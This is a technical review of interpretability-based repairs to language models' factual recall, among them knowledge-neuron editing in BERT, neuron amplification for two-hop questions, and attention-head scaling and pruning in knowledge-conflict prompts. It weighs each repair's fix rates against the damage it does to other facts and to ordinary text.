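In a 2021 discussion of the first version of Dai and colleagues' paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one commenter found even the 0.39% drop suspiciously large. Six neurons are about 0.02% of BERT's total. BERT's developers trained it with dropout, which switches off a random 10% of units at each step so that the model doesn't depend on any particular one. If zeroing every six neurons lowered the right answer's probability by 0.39%, zeroing 10% of all neurons would cut it about elevenfold. (The commenter said fiftyfold, which doesn't match the paper's figures.) A model trained with dropout should do much better than that, so the six neurons probably matter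 more to other facts than six random ones would. This extrapolation is crude, because damage from many neurons need not multiply in this way. Zeroing six random neurons and testing the same unrelated facts would have been a more direct check.

The neurons' activations are better evidence of specificity. Dai and colleagues measured the average activation of each fact's neurons on sentences from the web. The average was 0.451 on sentences that contain both the subject and the answer (with the answer blanked out), 0.020 on sentences that mention only the subject, and −0.018 on random ones. Doubling these activations should therefore do very little on most text. The relation seems to matter too. The neurons for Kurt Schwertsik's birthplace, Vienna, had an average activation of 4.96 on "Kurt Schwertsik was born in 1935 in Vienna" and −0.31 on a sentence about his studies at the Vienna Academy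 of Music.

But the subject-only sentences had a random word blanked out, so most of them didn't ask for a fact. How these neurons respond when the prompt asks for Azerbaijan's currency or official language remains open.

### What the overlap between facts predicts

In the published version, two facts with the same relation share 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts with different relations share 0.09. Each fact has about four knowledge neurons, so on average it shares roughly 30% of them with another fact of the same relation and 2% with a fact of a different relation. Even 0.09 is far above chance, since two random sets of four neurons in BERT would share about 0.0005. A better baseline would be somewhat higher, because knowledge neurons sit mostly in the upper layers.

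In the first version's examples, one of the shared neurons, neuron 1122 of layer 10, belongs to the sets for both Azerbaijan's capital and Schwertsik's birthplace. The relations differ, but both answers are cities. In GPT-2, too, the same neurons recur across many facts.

What the overlap implies depends on the operation. Suppose a neuron is in the sets for both "Baku" and "Vienna" as capitals.

- Zeroing it lowers the probability of both, because the method only selects neurons that support the right answer. Here the overlap predicts damage directly.
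- Doubling it probably raises both. The shared neurons are then harmless or even useful, and the danger comes from prompts where the neuron fires and supports a wrong answer. A neuron that promotes capitals could push "Canberra" when the prompt asks for Australia's largest city. The overlap figures leave out such cases altogether, since the neuron is not a knowledge neuron for the fact it spoils.
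- Rewriting its output weights so that they point towards "Baku" pushes the model towards "Baku" on the Austrian prompt as well. This should be the most harmful operation for facts with the same relation.

The figures are therefore a decent guide to the harm from zeroing and rewriting, but a poor guide to the harm from amplification, the usual form of repair.

### Erasing a relation

Dai and colleagues did measure the effects on other facts in their two studies of rewriting. In the first study, they tried to erase everything BERT knew about one relation, as a stand-in for deleting private information. In the paper's original version, they selected the neurons that belonged to at least five of the relation's facts and replaced those neurons' output weights with the vector for the unknown-word placeholder. They then measured BERT's accuracy on the erased relation and its perplexity on all other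 relations.

| Relation erased | Neurons rewritten | Accuracy on that relation | Perplexity on other relations | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| place of birth | 6 | 2.62% → 1.08% | 123.1 → 131.6 | 6.9% |
| country of citizenship | 18 | 43.33% → 26.44% | 142.0 → 144.7 | 1.9% |
| occupation | 9 | 1.09% → 0.55% | 121.9 → 126.5 | 3.8% |
| work location | 27 | 32.40% → 12.80% | 135.7 → 154.2 | 13.6% |

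In the published version, the rise on other relations ranges from 1.1% to 10.1%. Dai and colleagues call the influence moderate.

If perplexity covers only the missing word, which is the natural choice for a fill-in-the-blank test, a value of 135.7 means that the right answer typically has a probability of about 0.74%. After the erasure of work locations, that falls to about 0.65%. This is a small change for any one fact, but it comes from rewriting 27 neurons, or 0.07% of the total. The perplexity figures also include facts that BERT mostly didn't know, so they are a poor guide to how many correct answers broke.

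Erasing more neurons doesn't always do more damage. Erasing six neurons for place of birth did over three times as much harm as erasing 18 for citizenship. A single average over all other relations doesn't show which ones are harmed most. The overlap figures suggest that erasing work locations would mostly hurt questions with cities as answers, such as places of birth or death, and would not affect questions about musical instruments. If so, the damage to the questions about cities is much worse than 13.6%.

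### Updating single facts

The second study replaced one answer with another. For each of a fact's knowledge neurons, Dai and colleagues subtracted the word vector of the old answer from the output weights and added that of the new one:

$$w_u \leftarrow w_u - e_{\text{old}} + e_{\text{new}}$$

The first version supported this with only three repairs of real errors. BERT had answered that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft, that Haiti's official language was English, and that the software framework CherryPy was written in English. Changing four, five and seven neurons, respectively, corrected the answers to Apple, French and Python. On the Alignment Forum, the commenter who doubted the 0.39% objected that three hand-picked cases don't show how reliable the method is or what else changed. The commenter also pointed out that the model had probably already given the right answers substantial probability,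 so a small push was enough.

In the published version's systematic test, the update succeeded 34.4% of the time. When Dai and colleagues applied the same change to random neurons as a control, perplexity rose by 10.1 on other facts with the same relation and by 4.3 on facts with different relations. Random neurons have no special connection to the relation, so the larger rise within it probably comes from the vector they now write. A neuron that adds "French" and subtracts "English" whenever it fires will mostly disturb questions whose answers are languages, wherever in the model it sits. Some of the damage from a rewrite would therefore remain even if the method found perfectly specific neurons.

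### The same search finds neurons for grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, tested whether a knowledge neuron holds a fact and nothing else. They ran the same search on grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses", and looked for the neurons behind BERT's choice of "those".

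The search found one neuron for the plural and one for the singular. It identified the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those" and never for "this" or "that". The search seems to work as well for grammar as for facts, and the grammar neurons lie in the same upper layers as the fact neurons.

Zeroing the plural neuron affected many more words than the four in the search. It lowered the probability of "two", "both", "several" and other plural words, and raised that of most singular ones. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical with a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but usually appears with plurals. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of which words tend to occur together, and that these patterns only resemble grammar or knowledge.

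Niu and colleagues' results undermine the inference that a neuron the search selects for a fact is about that fact. If a neuron tracks words that go together, scaling it should affect every prompt where those words are candidates. The results aren't direct evidence that doubling the neurons for Baku would harm BERT's grammar, because Niu and colleagues did not report that the grammar neurons and the fact neurons are the same ones.

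Niu and colleagues also found that changing the neurons moved probabilities a lot but rarely changed which word the model ranked first. BERT's accuracy on the sentence pairs fell from 100% to 94.8% in the worst case, and by 2.0 to 2.7 points on three similar sets. For facts, they cite an evaluation of knowledge-neuron edits on two other models, in which the success rate ranged from 1.66% (GPT-J on CounterFact) to 47.86%. An intervention too weak to overturn a wrong answer will not overturn many right ones either. Low collateral damage from these neurons could therefore mean that the intervention is either precise or weak, and the fix rate is needed to tell which.

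In the method's favour, the sentence pairs and CounterFact are both hard targets. BERT starts out right on every pair in the main set, probably by a wide margin, and CounterFact requires a false answer. Repairing an error is easier when the right answer is already a close second.

Larger sets of neurons have larger effects. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that intervening on about 300 "value" neurons, or about 1,000 "query" neurons that help to activate them, can change a prediction significantly. These sets are far larger than four neurons, which fits with the evidence that models store a fact in several places and makes overlap with other facts more likely.

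### Amplifying the neurons to repair two-hop questions

In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang and colleagues (2024) come closest to a real repair with knowledge neurons. They studied questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" The model has to recall that General Motors made the car and that Mary Barra chairs General Motors. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and kept 1,072 questions for which all three models knew both facts separately, so a wrong answer to the combined question can't be due to a missing fact.

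Wang and colleagues first located the knowledge neurons for the two facts behind each two-hop question. They used at least five phrasings per fact, and the search took 96 GPU-hours per model. They found 22 to 28 neurons per fact on average. These neurons fired 8% to 13% less strongly on the two-hop questions than on simple questions about the same fact, which suggests that the model was not fully recalling it.

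They then multiplied the activations of both facts' neurons by a factor greater than 1 on questions the model had answered wrongly, and set the same neurons to zero on questions it had answered correctly. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of random neurons. All figures are in percent.

| Model | Accuracy before | Wrong answers fixed by amplifying | Same, random neurons | Right answers broken by zeroing | Same, random neurons |
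|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 64.1 | 31.1 | 2.7 | 77.3 | 9.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5 | 35.0 | 17.8 | 63.9 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.0 | 38.1 | 0.9 | 91.6 | 3.7 |

These results are strong for Mistral and Llama 3, where amplifying random neurons had almost no effect. They also partly answer Niu and colleagues, because the intervention corrected about a third of the wrong answers. Amplifying only the neurons for the first fact still fixed 18% to 21%. Those neurons support "General Motors", which isn't the final answer, so the gain can't come just from making the correct final answer more likely.

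The Llama 2 results are harder to trust. Scaling about 50 random neurons out of several hundred thousand fixed 17.8% of its wrong answers, and scaling the first fact's neurons fixed only slightly more, 19.6%. Many of its answers seem to change under small disturbances. When the prompt told the models to reason step by step, amplification fixed 54% to 56% of errors, but random neurons also fixed about 24% in Llama 3. The paper's accuracy gains also don't quite match its fix rates. Fixing 31.1% of Mistral's errors should add 11.2 points to its accuracy, but the paper reports 15.1. For Llama 3, the expected gain is 11.8 points and the reported gain is 8.0.

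The amplifying column is a fix rate, but the zeroing column is not the repair's break rate, because zeroing removes the neurons and the repair strengthens them. Wang and colleagues never amplified the neurons on questions the models already got right, and they report no test on other facts, ordinary text or other abilities. By the formula for the net change, amplifying the neurons on all 1,072 questions would leave Mistral and Llama 3 with fewer right answers overall if it broke more than about 17% of those they already had. For Llama 2, the limit is about 39%, because it started with fewer right answers.

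Two of their side results bear on the missing test. They counted shared neurons in 6,000 random pairs of facts and found averages of 1.0 for Mistral, 2.7 for Llama 2 and 3.7 for Llama 3. They present this as a sign that the sets differ, and they do, but it amounts to between 4% and 13% of a fact's neurons, against 2% for facts with different relations in BERT. (The two studies set different thresholds, so the comparison is rough.)

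They also measured the activation of the 26 neurons for the capital of France on other sentences that end in "Paris", such as one about the Seine and one about the Eiffel Tower. The activation was 56% to 83% of its level on "The capital of France is". Amplifying the neurons would therefore affect these sentences too, at more than half strength. This would do no harm, since "Paris" is the right word in all of them. None of the sentences mentions France but calls for a different answer, as "The currency of France is the" would.

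Each question also has its own set of neurons, and finding them requires the right answer. The models answer the simple questions correctly, so the search could use their answers, but asking the two simple questions in turn would be easier. A permanent repair would have to amplify the neurons for every failed question at once. For Mistral, that is 385 questions with about 45 neurons each, or up to 17,000 neurons, nearly 4% of all the neurons in its MLP layers. At that scale, the small overlaps between pairs of facts add up, so the results for 45 neurons at a time don't show how much damage the full repair would do.

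## Strengthening attention heads that favour remembered facts over the prompt

A model that can recall a fact may still get it wrong because the prompt contains a falsehood. If the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, many models output "London", even though they output "Warsaw" when given the question alone. Such prompts are convenient for testing repairs because the researcher knows both the right answer and the word that competes with it. The repair strengthens the attention heads that favour the remembered answer, or removes the heads that copy the false one.

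Copying from the prompt is usually a good thing, though. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, give the example of Argentina, who were football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model with older training data needs the prompt to correct it. Newer models still struggle both to follow the prompt when they should and to ignore it when they should not. According to *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points on tasks that required it to follow a passage that contradicted what it had learned, and false passages also lowered models' scores on tasks that called only for their own knowledge. A repair that favours memory therefore needs to be tested on cases where the prompt is right, which the first three studies of such repairs did not do.

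### A memory head in Pythia

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu and colleagues combined 248 countries with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts like the one about Poland. They measured how strongly each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4b pushes towards the remembered city rather than the stated one. They picked head 7 of layer 15 as the "memory head", tuned its scaling factor on 200 prompts, and applied that factor to the whole set.

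Without intervention, the model gave the remembered city 43% of the time and the one stated in the prompt 26%. Most of the other answers repeated the country's name. Reversing the head with α = −0.7 made the model give the stated city 86.2% of the time and the remembered one 4%. But strengthening the head, which is the repair, only increased the remembered city's share from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that MLP layers supply much of the remembered fact, so changing attention heads alone may not be enough.

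Yu and colleagues give little evidence on side effects, and most of it is unfavourable. Many of the directions in the head's output weights correspond to place names (one to "Italian", "Italy", "Naples" and "pasta"), so strengthening the head should push the model towards places on any prompt that activates the head. This may be why the scaling failed on CounterFact, whose answers also include names and dates. They report no substantial change in text quality but give no measurement.

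One of their counts suggests that the head affects more than the choice of city. After the reversal, the number of answers that began with "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 (13% of the prompts) to 57,440 (91%).

### Two attention weights in GPT-2

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, got a much larger gain from a narrower intervention. They took facts from CounterFact and built prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small repeated the false word on 96% of 10,000 prompts. Pythia-6.9B recalled the fact 30% of the time. (One could argue that a model that reads "Redefine" and then answers "Google" is doing what the prompt asks.)

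Two heads in GPT-2 small clearly favour the right answer: head 7 of layer 10 and head 10 of layer 11. Removing both cut the share of right answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Head 0 of layer 10, which appeared in the question about the capital of France, is among the heads that favour the prompt's answer.

The two helpful heads attend to "Google" and lower its logit by about 1.1 each, more than any other head does, but they hardly promote "Apple". Ortu and colleagues multiplied only the attention weight from the last position to the false word by a factor α. With α = 5, the share of right answers rose from 4% to 50% in GPT-2, and the same change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to 50%. They chose this value from 2, 5, 10 and 100 because it gave the most right answers. Every prompt in that search contained a falsehood, so the search did not penalise values that spoil useful copying.

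Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found that the result depends heavily on the choice of prompts. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model completes correctly when no false sentence comes first, but GPT-2 did so for only 5,179 of the 10,000. After Dotsinski and colleagues corrected the set, the repair still raised right answers from about 5% to 46%, but GPT-2 gave the false word more often in every subject area except cars, computers and telecommunications. Similar interventions on Llama 3.1 8B raised right answers only from 15% to 22%.

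They also replaced the unfinished second sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?" This alone got GPT-2 to answer 2,158 of 4,329 prompts correctly, so rewording the prompt helped about as much as scaling the heads. Combining the two methods cut false answers from 2,171 to 175, and they report that 94% of the answers were factual. But that percentage ignores answers that are neither the true word nor the false one, as CounterFact's neighbourhood score does. Right answers rose by only 593, to 2,751, while the model now gave 1,403 wrong answers that were neither word, more than two for each extra right answer.

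### Removing the heads that copy

Another approach is to remove the heads that copy from the prompt and leave the memory heads unchanged. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) did this in eight models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without help, and put a false statement in front of each.

Jin and colleagues ran the model on the normal prompt and on one with a placeholder in place of the false city. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from the placeholder prompt, held all other heads fixed, and measured how much the model's preference for the false city changed. The heads with the largest effect are the "context heads". They zeroed the top few percent, usually 5%, which is 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL.

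They chose the heads using questions about capitals and used the same heads for other relations. The table gives their results as percentages, averaged over the eight models. Before the intervention, almost every answer was either the remembered one or the one stated in the prompt.

| Question | Remembered answer before | Remembered answer after | Neither answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 50 | 94 | 3 |
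| Official language | 27 | 71 | 16 |
| Country of a city | 37 | 55 | 4 |
| Continent of a country | 28 | 55 | 13 |

The gain on capitals is large, and much of it carries over to official languages. But about one in six answers about languages is now neither the fact nor the falsehood in the prompt, although the model knew the fact. The worst case is Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on continents. Removing the heads there reduced copying from the prompt, but remembered answers rose only from 5.6% to 11.9%, while answers that were neither rose from about 1% to 43%.

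In their main test on more natural material, Jin and colleagues pruned the memory heads so that the models would rely more on the passages in the prompt. The test used 1,000 questions with five retrieved passages each, at least one of them relevant. In three models, the share of the correct answer that appeared in the output rose by about 4 to 7 points. Jin and colleagues did not test whether a model without its context heads can still use a correct passage, and they write that the effect of pruning on the models' original abilities "remains unexplored".

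In one experiment, when the prompt stated both the true capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time, mainly by copying it from the prompt rather than recalling it. This is a reason for concern, because a model that has lost its copying heads would have to answer in some other way.

### Copy suppression

GPT-2's two heads lower "Google" mainly because the word already appears in the prompt, whether or not it is the true answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 7 of layer 10 on ordinary web text and found that its main function is *copy suppression*, which means lowering the probability of words that already appear in the prompt. Earlier layers often predict a word simply because it has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they may predict "love". The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers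 its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

McDougall and colleagues tested this thoroughly. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. Removing everything from the head except copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. Head 10 of layer 11 also performs copy suppression, and it partly compensates when the first head is removed. They found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models.

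At normal strength, suppressing repeated words is useful because GPT-2 copies too much, but it hurts when the repeated word is correct. For example, the right continuation of "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the book to" is "Anna". On sentences of this type, both heads lower the score of the right name, but not by enough to change the model's top prediction.

A repair makes the push much stronger. In Ortu and colleagues' prompts, the two heads together add about −2.2 to the logit of the stated word, and scaling their attention to it adds a further $\alpha - 1$ times that amount. With $\alpha = 5$, the stated word loses another 8.7 or so, and its probability relative to a word that the heads leave alone falls by a factor of about 6,000. With $\alpha = 10$ it loses almost 20, and with $\alpha = 100$ more than 200. The final logits of the competing words are only around 15, so at that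 strength the two heads drown out the rest of the model. (This ignores normalisation and the way later layers respond.)

### When the prompt states the truth

*Tracing Facts or just Copies* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these heads suppress only statements that contradict the model's stored facts, or anything the model is about to copy. In the first case, strengthening the heads should do no harm when the prompt is true. In the second, it should also make the model less likely to repeat true statements.

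They first repeated the original experiment on GPT-2 with more values of α and different wordings of the false statement and the sentence to complete. In the "Consider" wording, the sentence becomes "Consider iPhone. It was developed by". The table shows how many of 10,000 answers were factual.

| False statement | Sentence to complete | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 | α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
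| plain | plain | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 | 70 |
| plain | "Consider" | 603 | 6,175 | 3,924 | 13 |
| "Consider" | plain | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 | 9 |
| "Consider" | "Consider" | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 | 61 |

In the plain version, factual answers rise from 412 to 5,274 at α = 10 and fall to 70 at α = 100. The best α depends on the wording. When the two sentences have the same form, the model copies more readily, and α = 10 works better. When the forms differ, α = 10 is too strong and gives over 2,000 fewer right answers than α = 5. As a control, Campregher and colleagues scaled randomly chosen heads in the same layers. GPT-2 mostly kept repeating the falsehood up to α = 10, so the gain comes from these particular heads.

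Then they replaced the false word in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", so the model only had to repeat a correct statement. The share of correct answers fell steadily as α increased. GPT-2 was right less than 90% of the time at α = 5 and less than 70% at α = 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at α = 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

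Copy suppression predicts this. The heads lower "Apple" just as they lowered "Google", because it is the word the model is about to copy. The true word remains the top prediction more often only because recall and copying both support it, which gives it a larger initial lead. If the heads lower it far enough, the model instead predicts a word that fits almost anywhere, such as "the" in "iPhone was developed by the" or "also" in "The official language of Australia is also".

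Dotsinski and colleagues found that Pythia completed 9,137 of its 10,000 test facts correctly from the bare sentence and got 863 wrong. With the true answer in the prompt and α = 10, it got more than 3,000 wrong. The repaired model therefore failed on over 2,000 facts that the original model got right from the bare sentence.

### Prompts that already contain the answer

Even on false prompts, the gain comes partly from copying the answer out of the prompt. Many CounterFact questions ask which company makes a product, and the product's name often contains the answer, as in "Nintendo DS Lite" or "Honda Aviator". Campregher and colleagues found that 62% of the GPT-2 prompts contained the answer in this way, and scored them separately. At α = 10, GPT-2 answered correctly on 71% of these prompts and on only 23% of the others. On the prompts without the answer, 45% of its replies were neither the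 fact nor the falsehood.

The repair lowers the model's attention-driven preference for one stated word, but other heads can still copy "Nintendo" from the product's name. Much of GPT-2's reported gain therefore comes from copying a different word, and prompts without such names would have given a much smaller gain. This problem affects Pythia less, because only 29% of its prompts contain the answer. On the rest, the repair still raised right answers from about 30% to about 40%. That 10-point gain is probably the best estimate of how much the repair helps real recall in Pythia, and it is about half of the 20 points that Ortu and colleagues reported.

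### Heads that help with one kind of fact and hurt another

Campregher and colleagues also sorted the facts by whether the answer is a place, a language or an organisation, and measured which word each head favours. In GPT-2, the two copy-suppressing heads favour the right answer in every category, but by different amounts.

Pythia's heads are more specialised. Head 18 of layer 20, one of the three that Ortu and colleagues strengthened, matters for places and languages but has very little effect on organisations. Head 5 of layer 24 favours the false word when the answer is a place and the right word when it is a language. Its average effect over all facts is close to zero (0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78), so ranking heads by their average effect would miss it. Someone who looked only at languages might strengthen it, which would make the model more likely to repeat false claims about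 places. Head 10 of layer 18 also favours the false word in some categories and the right word in others. Campregher and colleagues did not scale the heads separately for each category, so this damage is only a prediction.

The wording of a question can also change whether a model answers from memory or from the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues reran Yu and colleagues' test on 31 models, without scaling any heads, and found that rephrasing the question alone could change the share of remembered answers by as much as 95 percentage points (in Qwen3-14B). *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that memory heads and context heads can swap roles after a slight change in the conflict, and that the effects of several interventions do not simply add up. It proposes JUICE (Just Run Twice), a method that steers a model more reliably towards either its memory or the prompt, though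 steering towards memory doesn't help when the prompt is right.

### The cost for a model that relies on its prompt

Campregher and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of when the repair of GPT-2 does more good than harm. On false prompts, α = 5 raises the share of right answers from 4.1% to 50.3%, a gain of 46 points. On true prompts, it lowers the share by at least 10 points if the unmodified model repeats nearly every true statement, which is a reasonable assumption because the model repeats 96% of false ones.

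As with fix and break rates, the repair breaks even when the share of false prompts equals the loss divided by the gain plus the loss. For α = 5 this is 10/56, or about 18%. For α = 10 the gain is 49 points and the loss at least 30, so the repair only helps if more than about 38% of prompts are false. Raising α from 5 to 10 gains about 2 points on false prompts and loses roughly 20 on true ones, but someone who tuned α on false prompts alone would choose 10.

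If a system adds retrieved documents to the prompt and 5% of them are wrong, then by the same figures α = 5 would gain about 2 points and lose more than 9. With α = 10, the net loss would be about 26 points. The prompts behind these figures are very artificial, so the exact numbers won't carry over to a real system. But most documents in a working system should be correct, and this repair does the most harm when they are.

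The loss would probably be larger in practice, for two reasons. First, people mostly look up facts that the model doesn't know, and then the word in the prompt is its only source. Second, the experiments applied the scaling to one word, whose position the researchers knew in advance. A user who knew which word in a document was false could more easily delete it, so a general version would have to strengthen the heads' attention to every earlier word. Copy suppression would then also act on words the model should repeat, such as a character's name in a story or a variable in a computer program.

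## Removing the final layer's suppression of correct answers

A correct answer can also lose probability when the prompt contains no falsehood. Lv and colleagues found that "Paris" is a strong candidate in GPT-2 small by the end of layer 10, but that layer 11, the final layer, makes it much less likely. They saw similar drops in larger GPT-2 models, OPT-1.3B and Llama 2. They call this an anti-overconfidence mechanism and propose a repair that removes it.

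### How the last layer lowers the answer

The prompts are the same 225 about capitals as in their account of recall, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". Applying the unembedding matrix partway through the model gives the probability that the capital would have if the model stopped there. This probability averages 13.41% after layer 11's attention heads and 5.53% after the layer's MLP, which produces the final output.

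Many heads in layer 11 each seem to contribute a little to the suppression. The two copy-suppressing heads in layers 10 and 11 are not the main cause. When Lv and colleagues removed the country's identity from the outputs of those two heads, the capital's probability rose only slightly, because the two heads mostly suppress the country's name. Most of the contributing heads in layer 11 attend to the first token of the prompt, which usually means that a head is idle, but an idle head still copies something. Some of these heads copy frequent words such as "the", "and" and "a" to the last position, which reduces the capital's share of the probability.

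To study the MLP, Lv and colleagues approximated its output as a weighted sum of what it receives, plus a constant vector $b$:

$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r r$$

Here $a_h$ is the output of head $h$ in the same layer, and $r$ is the residual stream entering the layer. Both $b$ and the weights were fitted to the capital prompts. In GPT-2 small, $b$ points in nearly the same direction as the average of all word vectors, weighted by how often each word occurs (cosine similarity 0.933). Adding $b$ therefore moves the output towards an "average" word.

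A stricter check is whether $b$ points away from the capital and towards this average word. It does in GPT-2 medium (similarity 0.976) and less clearly in GPT-2 large (0.661), but the similarity is low in GPT-2 small, the model with the best-known repair result. Lv and colleagues tested the idea only on GPT-2 models and call it anecdotal.

### The two repair steps

The first step changes where the last layer's heads attend. The main text describes masks that block attention to the first position, while the appendix describes stricter masks that let each head attend only to the final position. The second step subtracts $b$ from the residual stream after the MLP. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that GPT-2 small assigns to the capital.

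| Point in layer 11 | No repair | Heads masked | Heads masked and $b$ subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the heads | 13.41 | 31.68 | 31.68 |
| After the MLP (final output) | 5.53 | 15.51 | 25.93 |

Even after both steps, the MLP still lowers the capital from 31.68% to 25.93%, so $b$ accounts for only part of its effect.

These figures are average probabilities, not the share of prompts the model gets right. Lv and colleagues do not report how often the capital became the model's top prediction, so the fix rate is unknown. With an average of 26%, "Paris" could now rank first on many prompts or still rank below "not", which GPT-2 tends to prefer here.

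The appendices repeat the experiment with questions about which company developed a product, with the phrasing "France's capital is", and with other models. In Llama 2, the last layer's heads promote the right answer, so masking them would probably do harm, but subtracting $b$ still works. None of these tests uses ordinary text. The paper reports a KL divergence of 0.21, but this measures how well the fitted formula reproduces the real MLPs, not how much the repair changes the model.

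The prompts are also too uniform to reveal much damage. Every capital prompt ends in "is" and every product prompt in "by". A head that can attend only to the final position copies from that word at full strength. The repair worked when that word was "is", but in ordinary text it could be any word. The constant may also be specific to the task, since the same method applied to layer 10 gave a constant that points from countries to their capitals.

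The stricter masks also switch off useful copying by head 2 of layer 11, which carries the country's name to the last position when the prompt says "France's capital is". They stop head 10 of layer 11 from suppressing words that appear earlier in the prompt. Ortu and colleagues' repair of the same model strengthens this suppression, so a model can hardly have both repairs at once.

### What the repair would do to ordinary text

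The effect of subtracting $b$ on fluency is fairly easy to predict, because the last layer has no later layers that could respond to the change. Let $\sigma$ be the scale by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream, and treat it as fixed. The subtraction then multiplies the odds of any word $w$ against any other word $v$ by

$$\exp\left(\frac{(W_U[v] - W_U[w]) \cdot b}{\sigma}\right)$$

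This factor doesn't depend on the prompt's topic. If $b$ points towards frequent words, the repaired model penalises frequent words everywhere, including where they are correct.

On the capital prompts, the subtraction roughly doubled the odds of the right answer. Suppose it also halves the odds of "the" at a point in a news story where the model rightly gives that word a probability of 40%. The probability then falls to 25%. One such change is harmless, but frequent words make up much of any text, and a model whose odds for "the" and "and" are always reduced will eventually produce strange sentences.

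The unrepaired model's 5.53% probability for "Paris" may not be a mistake. GPT-2's task is to predict the next word, and people who write "the capital of France is" often continue with "a", "not" or "located". A low probability for "Paris" can therefore be a good prediction of the text, even though "Paris" is the only good answer to the question.

### The argument that damage is to be expected

During training, the loss for each word is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0.7 for a probability of 50%, 4.6 for 1%, and 9.2 for 0.01%. Making a prediction less confident therefore raises the loss a little when the prediction is right and lowers it a lot when it is wrong. Lv and colleagues suggest that the last layer suppresses answers for this reason. If they are right, removing the suppression should raise the average loss on text like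 the training data. Removing it makes the right answer more likely on prompts about capitals, so the loss on other text would have to rise by more than enough to offset that improvement.

Lv and colleagues infer the mechanism's purpose from its effect on one kind of prompt and never measure the loss with and without it. The argument also assumes that the repaired model will be used on text like its training data. A system that only answers short factual questions might well do better with less suppression. A higher loss may also have no noticeable effect. If every prediction becomes more confident but the ranking of candidate words stays the same, a model that always picks its first choice will write the same text.

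### Removing neurons from GPT-2's last MLP

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) studied the MLP that Lv and colleagues' second step corrects. For each of 20 factual prompts, he used Dai and colleagues' attribution method to find the 20 neurons in this MLP with the most influence on the right answer, and set them to zero. The answer's probability rose by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas it should have fallen if these neurons stored the fact. It rose on 17 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, barely changed on two and fell by 2.1 points on one. The MLP therefore seems to suppress correct answers, as Lv and colleagues also concluded using a quite different method, regression.

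(Dai and colleagues had found the opposite in BERT, but they selected neurons that support the answer. Balogh probably ranked neurons by the size of their influence, whatever its direction.)

Balogh also measured damage to ordinary text, but with other neurons. He had identified 20 "exception" neurons, which are active mainly where the MLP changes the prediction a lot. Removing all of them raised perplexity on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text from 31.79 to 32.44, or about 2%. They form three groups:

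| Neurons removed | Apparent role | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 "core" neurons | push towards "the", "in", "and", "a" | +0.2% |
| 10 "differentiators" | suppress wrong candidates | +1.3% |
| 5 "specialists" | respond to paragraph and clause boundaries | −0.3% |
| all 20 | | +2.1% |

A 2% rise in perplexity adds about 0.02 to the average loss. That is roughly 7% of the gap between GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, which is about 0.29 on web text. The core neurons come closest to what Lv and colleagues describe, and removing them did almost no damage. This is evidence that removing at least this part of the mechanism does not severely harm fluency.

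The 8-point gain on facts and the 2% loss on text came from removing different neurons, so they don't measure the benefit and harm of a single repair. On average, 7.3 of a prompt's 20 most influential neurons were among the 27 that Balogh had named, and 2.6 of these were "consensus" neurons, a separate group that is active on most text, leaving fewer than five exception neurons per prompt. He did not test either set on both facts and text. As in Wang and colleagues' repair of two-hop questions, finding the most influential neurons also requires knowing the right answer to each prompt.

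Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 prompts, and they account for nearly all of the overlap. A better test, which would be easy to run, would zero only these eight on new factual prompts and on ordinary text, to show both the benefit and the harm of the same intervention. The current evidence is one author's study of one small model, with 20 factual prompts and text from Wikipedia only.

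### Higher probabilities and worse predictions

Balogh's other results show that the last MLP lowers the probability of the correct next token on ordinary text as well. He sorted the 204,800 tokens by how many of the seven consensus neurons were active and measured how much the MLP changed this probability. The MLP raised it where few of the neurons were active and lowered it where most were. His figures imply an average drop of about one percentage point across all tokens.

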